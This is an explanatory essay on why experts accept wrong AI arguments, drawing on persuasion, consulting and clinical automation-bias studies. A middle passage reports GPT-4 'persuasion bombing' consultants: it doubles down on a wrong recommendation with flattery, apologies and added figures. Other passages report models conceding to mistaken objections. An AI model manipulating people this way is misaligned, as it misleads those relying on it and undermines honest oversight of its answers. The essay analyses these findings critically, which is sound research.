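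Peer and Babad's result limits what can be concluded from the famous study. A professional may call an AI argument clear and well written without accepting its conclusion, so researchers measuring false assent have to ask whether professionals accept it. However, Peer and Babad's participants were students, who may blame their own ignorance rather than the lecturer when they notice they have learned nothing from a lecture.

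*Discover's Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* reprints the summary of another experiment, which varied both the content of a lecture and its delivery. After watching a lecture, 207 students rated it and took a 26-question test. They gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but not when it was lively. They also scored better on the test after lively lectures, so good delivery helped them learn. A reader who distrusted every well-written argument would lose that benefit.

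### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested written text, which lacks a lecturer's voice and manner. The 200 participants all had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. One abstract had an added sentence from an unrelated paper, with an equation that made no sense in its new context. In that sentence, as quoted in Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013), a mathematical model "is developed to describe sequential effects".

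Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation as higher quality, but Eriksson did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

The experiment avoids the main weakness of the Dr. Fox lecture by comparing abstracts with and without the meaningless addition. But judging two short abstracts online involves much less care than a professional review, and participants who rated an abstract more highly did not necessarily accept a false conclusion. The difference between fields is also less certain than the overall result. Participants chose their own degrees, so the groups may have differed in more than mathematical training, and finding no effect in one group is weaker evidence than finding a reliable difference between the groups.

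If the difference is real, the limits of an expert's competence may depend more on methods than on subjects. Sociology, the subject of the abstract, is closer to the work of people with social science degrees than to that of engineers or physicians, yet the engineers and physicians were among those who were not swayed, because they were better able to judge the added part. A sociologist could be well equipped to judge an AI argument about families or schools until it turns to a statistical model, while an engineer could judge the model well but miss an error about how families behave.

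### Near the edge and wholly outside

Experts may accept wrong arguments for different reasons depending on how far the question is from their main expertise. The financial analyst in the earlier example is most skilled at forecasting a company's sales. Judging the value of its shares is a related task, but largely beyond the analyst's skill. If the company makes medicines, whether its new drug works is a question for a different kind of expert.

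Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, offered people a choice between betting on their own answer to a question and betting on a lottery. The lottery's chance of winning matched the person's stated confidence, so someone who was 70% sure of an answer was offered a lottery with a 70% chance. The two bets are equally good if the stated confidence is sincere. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject preferred to bet on their own judgment, and even paid a significant premium to do so. People who did not consider themselves knowledgeable showed no such preference.

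If the analyst's real chance of being right is 60%, choosing their own judgment over the lottery lowers their chance of winning by ten percentage points. Feeling competent can make overconfidence more harmful, because people rely on their own judgment even more than their stated confidence justifies. An expert near the edge of their field who still feels knowledgeable may similarly prefer their own check to a colleague's. The analyst would probably hand the question about the drug to someone else. Heath and Tversky studied bets, not how people check arguments, so this is a prediction.

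People who defer to others on a question can still accept a wrong argument if they defer to the wrong source. Eriksson suggests that people in fields with little mathematical training are too much in awe of mathematics. A reader who is in awe of an equation need not be overconfident. They may know that they cannot check it and assume that whoever wrote it could. They are trusting the author, whereas the conjecture is about readers' confidence in their own checking.

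Ratings of an abstract don't show whether readers were taken in by a meaningless equation because of overconfidence or awe. To find out, researchers could ask people beforehand how likely they would be to notice such an equation. Those who are taken in should have given high estimates if overconfidence is responsible and low estimates if awe is.

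## Consultants challenging GPT-4, and the confidence of newer models when they are wrong

Most of the people who rated Eriksson's nonsense equation were judging research far from their own work. In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested how professionals handle wrong material in their own field. It gave 758 of its consultants, mostly early in their careers, realistic assignments and let some of them use GPT-4, then the most capable LLM available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results.

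About half of the consultants (385) developed ideas for a new shoe. GPT-4 helped those who had it complete 12.2% more tasks, work 25.1% faster and get higher marks for quality. The other half (373) worked on a business case that the organisers had designed to mislead GPT-4.

### A case that GPT-4 was expected to get wrong

In this case, the consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, an invented clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had to choose one brand to invest in and defend that choice in a memo of 500 to 750 words. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the conclusion. According to BCG's own account, the organisers made the case complex enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. A consultant could still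 solve it by reading the material carefully or by guiding GPT-4 through the problem.

Each consultant first solved a similar case without AI. The organisers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after about half an hour of training in using it. Their performance could affect their bonuses. Graders who did not know the right answer also scored each memo from 1 to 10 for how clear, persuasive and coherent it was.

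| Group | Right | Average time | Score of wrong memos | Score of right memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The table's memo scores for the two groups with GPT-4 are the score of the group without AI plus the paper's estimate of the AI's effect.

Because the consultants were assigned to groups at random, those with GPT-4 would have been right about 84.5% of the time without it. So at least 14 in every 100 consultants, and at least 24 in every 100 of those who had been through the training, were wrong because of GPT-4. The true numbers could be higher, since GPT-4 may also have helped a few people who would otherwise have been wrong.

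Most consultants still got the case right with GPT-4. BCG writes that even participants warned about wrong answers did not challenge the tool's output, but some must have, since 60% of the trained group recommended the right brand.

The training result is still surprising, because the trainers had shown consultants an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of problem. BCG wonders whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. That is possible, but nobody measured their confidence. They may instead have learned to give GPT-4 more of the work, which would explain why they finished fastest. The difference in accuracy between the two GPT-4 groups could also be partly luck, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the training had no effect.

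The memo scores bear on one premise of the conjecture, that AI arguments stay fluent when they are wrong. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 7, higher than the 6 for right memos written without it. A senior partner judging the memos by the quality of their argument would have preferred many of the wrong ones. The exact scores are uncertain because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong, but the estimated benefit from GPT-4 was clear for both right and wrong memos. The graders scored the reasoning, though, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the recommendation.

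### Whose competence had the edge

The Kleding case was well within the consultants' competence. BCG uses similar cases in job interviews, and five in six of the consultants who worked alone solved it. But the case was beyond GPT-4's limits. The paper calls those limits a "jagged frontier" because an AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

This complicates the conjecture that false assent is most common at the edge of an expert's competence. An expert's risk also depends on how many wrong arguments the AI produces, and an AI can be unreliable on a question that is routine for the expert. In the first section's invented example, experts catch 90% of wrong arguments at the centre of their field. If GPT-4's first answer to the Kleding case was always wrong, as the organisers intended, the consultants who used it overcame the error only 60 to 71% of the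 time.

Competence offered some protection. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' analysis, consultants who had solved the earlier case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve this one, and those with a year or less at the firm were about 12 points less likely. But BCG reports that even the top performers on the earlier case did 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it.

The experiment used only one case of this kind and no comparison task from outside the consultants' field, so it cannot show whether they would have accepted more errors there.

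### What happened when consultants pushed back

Steven Randazzo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, examined the consultants' conversations with GPT-4 on the Kleding case. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from MIT's business school, they used a record of 4,339 prompts to follow 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output.

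When a consultant asked for clarification or pointed out an inconsistency, GPT-4 often defended its original recommendation more strongly. It began by adding statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, compliments and assurances of effort. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of tactics but kept the same conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

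To code the replies, they sorted the tactics into the three classical categories of rhetoric:

- *Ethos*, or appeals to credibility, included apologising for an error while calling it minor, and displaying calculations.
- *Logos*, or appeals to logic, included comparisons based on data and precise-looking figures.
- *Pathos*, or appeals to emotion, included praising the consultant's judgment and writing "we", as if the two were partners.

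If a consultant pointed out that GPT-4 had ignored the interviews, it might therefore apologize (ethos), add a new table of sales figures (logos) and compliment the consultant's sharp reading (pathos), but still make the same recommendation.

These codes describe how GPT-4 argued, not whether it was right, so a good analyst who defended a correct recommendation with calculations and comparisons would receive some of them too. LLMs also write this way when nobody is challenging them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found more persuasive techniques in LLM replies than in people's replies on the forum site Reddit, even when nobody had asked the LLMs to persuade. Some of the rhetoric coded in GPT-4's answers may therefore be its ordinary style. The important finding is that GPT-4's rhetoric intensified after consultants challenged it.

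GPT-4's rhetoric could also increase over a conversation partly because the easy disputes end early. A consultant who receives a satisfactory answer stops asking, so long exchanges tend to be the ones in which GPT-4 had no good answer.

The study does not show that the rhetoric caused wrong decisions. It did not randomly vary the style of GPT-4's replies, so it could not compare consultants who received heavy persuasion with similar consultants who received a plain answer. GPT-4's first recommendation, given before any challenge, may have caused most of the errors. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same wrong recommendation and having the AI answer challenges either with elaborate rhetoric or with one plain sentence that repeats its reason.

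The study did not measure the consultants' calibration either. Nobody asked them how sure they were of their own view before they saw GPT-4's, or how likely they thought they were to notice a mistake. The closest evidence is informal feedback from many participants, who told BCG they found GPT-4's rationale very convincing. Randazzo suggests in Walsh's article that some people are persuaded while others are worn down until they accept the output. Only those who are persuaded need be overconfident. A consultant who is worn down may submit the wrong brand while still doubting it, and would probably welcome a colleague's help.

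### How many consultants challenged GPT-4

Accounts of the study disagree about its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants instead of 72. The original experiment's two GPT-4 groups also had 244 people in total (119 and 125), so the 72 were probably the consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output, out of 244 who used it. The number of prompts, 4,339, supports this explanation. If 72 people had written them all, they would have averaged 60 each in sessions of about half an hour, or two a minute, whereas 244 people would have averaged about 18 each, which is much more plausible.

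If so, about seven in ten consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the conversation. Some may have checked its answer against the spreadsheet and interview notes, which the chat would not show. Others presumably accepted the first answer, so GPT-4's persuasion when challenged cannot explain their errors. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, is a simpler explanation for that group.

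Downes, who writes about technology in education, objects that the researchers studied an old model and that the case may not have a correct answer. A student might reasonably defend a different choice of brand against a professor, and nobody would call that manipulation. The objection has some force, because BCG's experts chose the answer that counted as correct. However, 84.5% of the consultants working alone chose that answer from three options, so it was not arbitrary. Their agreement doesn't prove it correct, since people trained by one firm could share a mistake, as most of the entrants at Ballina did.

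### What an AI's reply to a challenge is worth

Asking an LLM whether it is sure can be a useful check if it backs down more often when it is wrong. Suppose an LLM stands by 90% of its right answers when challenged and 30% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a firm reply then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.3, or three. If the LLM stands by 90% of both, the multiplier is one, so a firm reply is no evidence that the answer is right, even when it comes with supporting figures. A consultant who does not know these rates cannot tell whether a firm reply is evidence.

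Other LLMs have the opposite fault and change their answers too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that a user's full rebuttal persuaded GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, in 36.2% of cases and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano in 74.6%. When the models were asked to act as neutral judges instead, these rates fell to 26.5% and 66.1%, although a third model, GPT-4o-mini, was easier to persuade as a judge. The paper also suggests that rebuttals may succeed partly because of their length, regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

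If such a model would concede just as readily to a mistaken objection, its concession is no evidence that the expert was right. The expert may still feel that their checking has worked.

LLMs usually keep rejecting a user's claim when it is obviously false. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven LLMs in which researchers kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the falsehood. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. The Kleding case was harder because the answer was not obvious to either side.

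LLMs therefore do not always defend their answers against experts as GPT-4 did. Whether a model defends or abandons an answer seems to depend on the model, the question and the form of the challenge. It is safer to check the answer against something outside the conversation, as the researchers recommend in Walsh's article. In the Kleding case, that meant returning to the interview notes.

### Newer models and the questions they cannot answer

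GPT-4 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and current LLMs might solve the Kleding case easily. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that a new model can bring any given task within the frontier. A more accurate model gives experts fewer wrong arguments, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot. That depends on whether its answers sound less certain when they are more likely to be wrong.

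Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident and Amplify Human Bias*, gave five LLMs reasoning problems with known answers and asked how confident they were in their solutions, much as psychologists ask people. All five were overconfident, and most so where they were least accurate, because their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. The internists in Meyer and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern. If an LLM and the expert checking it both have this problem, neither one's confidence gives the other much warning of a mistake.

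Participants in the same research were about as accurate as the more advanced LLMs but much less overconfident. Seeing an LLM's input made people more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. Advice can thus improve people's answers while making people less aware of which ones are wrong.

A more recent test, AA-Omniscience from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. This rate varied widely between leading models in autumn 2026. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

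The last column of the table is a hypothetical calculation in which every model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, so only the guessing differs.

| Model | Developer | Guessed when it lacked the right answer | Wrong among answers given, if 60% of questions were answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% | 25% |
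| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | 3% |

Astra would give 0.59 × 40 = 23.6 wrong answers out of 83.6 in total, or 28%. Argon would give 1.6 out of 61.6, or 3%. Astra's answers would therefore be wrong about ten times as often as Argon's, although both models know the same amount in this example.

The real models differ in how much they know, so the last column does not rank them by how often they are wrong. A model could also get a low rate by declining questions it might well have answered. The test does not measure calibration directly, because the models do not state probabilities. A model that guesses often would still be well calibrated if it attached a low probability to each guess, which would give readers some warning.

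The results show that a capable LLM need not guess confidently. Argon usually declined questions beyond its competence, as Kahneman and Klein say good structural engineers do. But general ability does not remove the problem. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second among all the models it had tested, yet Astra guessed on most of the questions it could not answer correctly. AA-Omniscience tests facts rather than arguments, however, and an argument can fail through one bad inference even when every fact in it is true.

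### Professional persuaders and the people they tried to persuade

The consultants were using GPT-4 to solve a problem, and it had not been told to persuade them. Other researchers have told AI systems to change people's minds and compared them with skilled humans. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

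The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, who had advantages that few persuaders get in practice: they chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the AI systems moved people's views on policy questions about 5 points further than the debaters and canvassers did. AI also raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

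The experts in these experiments were experts in persuasion, and their role was to persuade others. The experiments did not select the people being persuaded for their knowledge of the issues. The results therefore cannot show that AI would persuade experts about their own subject, such as a tax economist about tax. Experiments in which physicians saw wrong AI diagnoses come closer to testing this.

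The explanation transfers better. Hackenburg and colleagues found signs that the AI's advantage came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. GPT-4 likewise answered the consultants' first challenges with more statistics. An expert may judge such material better than a member of the public would, but an AI supplies more of it to judge than a human opponent would.

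Suppose an AI's case contains 25 factual claims, two of them false, and a reviewer has time to look up five at random. The chance of missing both false claims is (20/25) × (19/24), or about 63%. The reviewer could easily find five correct claims and conclude that the case was well researched. If a human opponent made only five claims, the same reviewer could check them all.

In three earlier experiments, Hackenburg and other researchers had 19 LLMs discuss 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 people. The researchers made some of the LLMs more persuasive through extra training or instructions about how to argue. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce factual accuracy, so someone checking the arguments of the most persuasive LLMs would have more inaccurate claims to reject.

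People may be persuaded by the number of facts and figures rather than by the false ones among them. A system pushed to produce more could run out of reliable ones and start including doubtful ones. In either case, a developer who trained an LLM only to win readers' agreement could unintentionally make its errors more common.

People also seem to argue less with AI than with other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but an LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Participants in pilot studies said they saw little point in trying to change an AI's opinion because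 it cannot truly hold one or because its position is fixed.

A reviewer who does not argue back loses a chance to find a weak step. This would apply to the many consultants who apparently never challenged GPT-4, even though they had a right answer to find and could earn a bonus. Tomaino's participants had no bonus to earn and no right answer to find, so changing their minds about exercise did not mean accepting a false claim.

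Some researchers doubt that these results hold outside the laboratory. Tadepalli argues that superhuman persuasion, if it worked in practice, should already be visible in politics, and finds no evidence of it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world.

One likely reason for the difference is that a voter can ignore a chatbot, while a participant in an experiment has agreed to talk to it. This matters less for expert review, because an expert whose job is to check an AI's argument also has to read it and give a verdict. Unlike most participants, though, the expert knows the subject, has time to consult other sources and faces professional consequences for being wrong. Consultants working on the Kleding case had some of all three, and GPT-4 still led many of them to the wrong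 brand.

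## Clinicians shown wrong AI diagnoses

Medicine allows a stricter test than the Kleding case, because researchers usually know the correct diagnosis and can choose when the advice will be wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known experiment from before LLM advice was common. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the software suggested a category and could display a heatmap (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had decided in advance which ones would be wrong.

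The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate a system is and sees it get ten out of ten right should estimate a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) chance, or about 92%, that its next answer is right. In the next 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong, so the system was right 70% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

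| Radiologists | Number | Average time reading mammograms | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups overruled correct suggestions about equally often, in 18 to 20% of readings. Experience therefore made radiologists better at recognising which suggestions to overrule, without making them more sceptical in general. Practice with mammograms may matter more than years in medicine. The middle group averaged 5.4 years of experience but just over a year with mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and they resisted wrong suggestions only slightly better than the beginners.

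The radiologists did not read any mammograms without advice, so they might have misread some of the 12 anyway. In a later study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans both with and without AI. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both times, although each group contributed only 30 such readings.

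A false all-clear can be harmful too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and more briefly, which reduced their chance of noticing the mistake.

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most and were also the least confident in their own ratings, with a median confidence of two out of ten. They probably deferred to the AI because they knew their limits. This fits the idea that confidence in one's answer protects against wrong advice, but it doesn't fit the idea that people accept false claims because they are overconfident. The researchers didn't ask the radiologists how likely they were to notice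 a wrong suggestion.

Seeing the results of wrong AI advice may not be enough for clinicians to recognize the error. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The medicine worked equally well for both groups, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the outcomes.

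### When agreement is not persuasion

A physician whose diagnosis matches a wrong AI suggestion may have made the same mistake independently. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the diagnosis had already been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 it had changed from right to wrong.

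Those 12 are still a sizeable share of the cases where the AI could have done harm. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses had been right without AI, so its errors overturned at least 31% of the correct ones. Across the whole trial, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI, while accuracy fell in 32.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions every time, but the doctors saw them in only 140 consultations, which helps separate persuasion from agreement that would have happened anyway. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 56.9% of the time if they could see it and 40.4% of the time if they could not. Seeing the suggestion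 may therefore explain only about 17 percentage points of the 56.9%, and even that difference could be due to chance.

The assistant also helped. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it. The improvement was 44 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases, while doctors did slightly worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter. The researchers defined hard cases as those that the unassisted doctors had got wrong, so a case those doctors missed through bad luck would look both hard and greatly improved by the assistant. Some of the pattern may come from this selection, much as luck can produce a hard–easy effect. If the rest is real, AI advice helps doctors most on the cases where they are least able to check it.

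Rejecting good advice also causes errors. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal disease, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found per 1,000 women from 5.0 to 6.4 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Physicians should usually accept advice from a system this useful, so a high acceptance rate is not in itself a sign of poor judgment.

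### Bare answers and explained answers

An AI's explanation could help physicians spot its mistakes or make its wrong answers more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without advice or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats, and did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

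The first format gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third gave step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Where the table gives a range, agreement differed depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the second format, agreement means giving the first diagnosis listed.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
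|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists were neither more nor less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a bare answer. This counts against the worry that fluent reasoning is what misleads experts. Spitzer and colleagues write that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to override GPT-4, which fits the comparison with the list but not with the bare answer.

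Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were still the most accurate, by 12.2 points over those without advice and by 7.2 points over those who saw only its answer. The 7.2-point advantage probably arose because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and because radiologists accepted more of its right answers.

The list led to the most agreement with wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so readers stop considering others. But the formats also produced different errors. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the bare answer and four with the reasoning, and some of these errors may have been more convincing than others. The radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so agreement again includes mistakes they would have made alone.

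When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis, the correctness of its reasoning made little difference to whether radiologists agreed with it. They agreed 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. They may have recognised the diagnosis themselves and skimmed the rest. Their agreement shows only that they accepted the diagnosis, so a hospital could not treat it as a review of the reasoning.

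Studies of other explanations have found mixed effects. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two from 2023. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by an LLM made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. More agreement is an improvement when the diagnoses are right, so this result alone does not show that the explanations did harm.

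*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that clinicians were more confident in their diagnoses when they saw the AI's explanations than when they saw its answer alone, but no more accurate. Raising confidence without improving accuracy worsens calibration for anyone already overconfident. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found a small gain in accuracy, from 84.0% to 86.3% in one part of the study. The gain was unrelated to the dermatologists' experience.

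Advice can affect confidence similarly even when the diagnosis doesn't change. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. Those who had changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. They may have become more or less confident without finding anything new in the image.

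### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Physicians can check some AI advice against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before an LLM answers, and shows the passages it used. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

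The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they did not simply defer to CORA.

Whether they did so depended heavily on the citations.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong |
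|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In 15 decisions, a physician working in their own specialty had the right answer, examined the evidence for a wrong one, judged that evidence sound and switched. The conjecture is that experts go wrong in a similar way, by letting a check that finds no fault override what they already believed.

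However, the researchers did not randomly vary the citations. Physicians who already found CORA's answer plausible may have rated its sources more generously, in which case being persuaded led to the rating rather than the reverse. The numbers are also small. A firmer test would randomly attach either a supportive-looking source or an irrelevant one to the same wrong answer. Adding a group that saw no sources would show whether citations make physicians more likely to accept a wrong answer.

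The study allows a rough estimate of how well looking for a supporting source catches errors. Three physicians rated the sources for 192 questions, and the majority decided. Based on the reported percentages, they found support for 143 of CORA's 168 right answers and 11 of its 24 wrong ones. The check therefore caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) and cast doubt on 15% of the right ones. Finding support should multiply the odds that CORA is right by about 1.9 (0.85/0.46).

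That is useful evidence but far from decisive, and it is similar to the factor of 1.7 for the hypothetical expert who caught 40% of errors. The physicians were working in their own field, where the example in the first section assumed an expert would catch 90%. But checking sources is only one part of reviewing an answer, and a dermatologist may also notice errors that no source reveals.

### Trained physicians and altered advice

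Half an hour of training did not protect BCG's consultants from GPT-4's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered their limits and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases.

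| Measure | Original advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases without inserted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference in first-choice diagnoses on those cases was about 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice could have been larger.

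The comparison group had correct advice, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about the research, calls these physicians unassisted. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from physicians who would have been wrong without advice but right with correct advice. The trial had no unaided group to measure this share, but a companion trial of 60 trained physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that it could be large. KAUST reports that accuracy improved by 27.5 points in that trial. If correct advice had helped as much in the later trial, physicians without any advice would have scored about 57%, well below the 73.3% of those whose advice was wrong half the time. This comparison is rough because the cases may have differed in difficulty.

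Twenty hours of training did not enable physicians in the trial to use the good recommendations and discard the bad ones. The trial could not test whether the training helped, because all the participants had received it.

### Less experienced doctors and less familiar topics

The scan-reading studies found that less experienced readers were easier to mislead, and other research suggests a similar pattern. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues showed lay people and primary care physicians AI diagnoses of skin conditions with explanations, and experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research showing that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

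These are differences between people, while the conjecture is about one expert moving between topics. Suppose senior doctors accept 30% of wrong AI suggestions and juniors accept 60%. The seniors might accept 30% on every topic, or 10% on their main topic and 50% on a neighbouring one. If they met both topics equally often, the average would be 30% either way, but only the second pattern would support the conjecture.

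Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 28 physicians for *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, seven in each of four groups: doctors who had recently finished their residency, senior doctors from other specialties, blood specialists and consultant blood specialists. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first without help, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and again after reading the model's reasoning.

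The recent residents and the doctors from other specialties improved significantly after seeing the suggestions, while the two groups of blood specialists did not. The specialists had less room to improve because they had done better alone. The step-by-step reasoning produced no significant further improvement in any group. Every physician saw the list first, so the study did not test how they would respond to the reasoning by itself.

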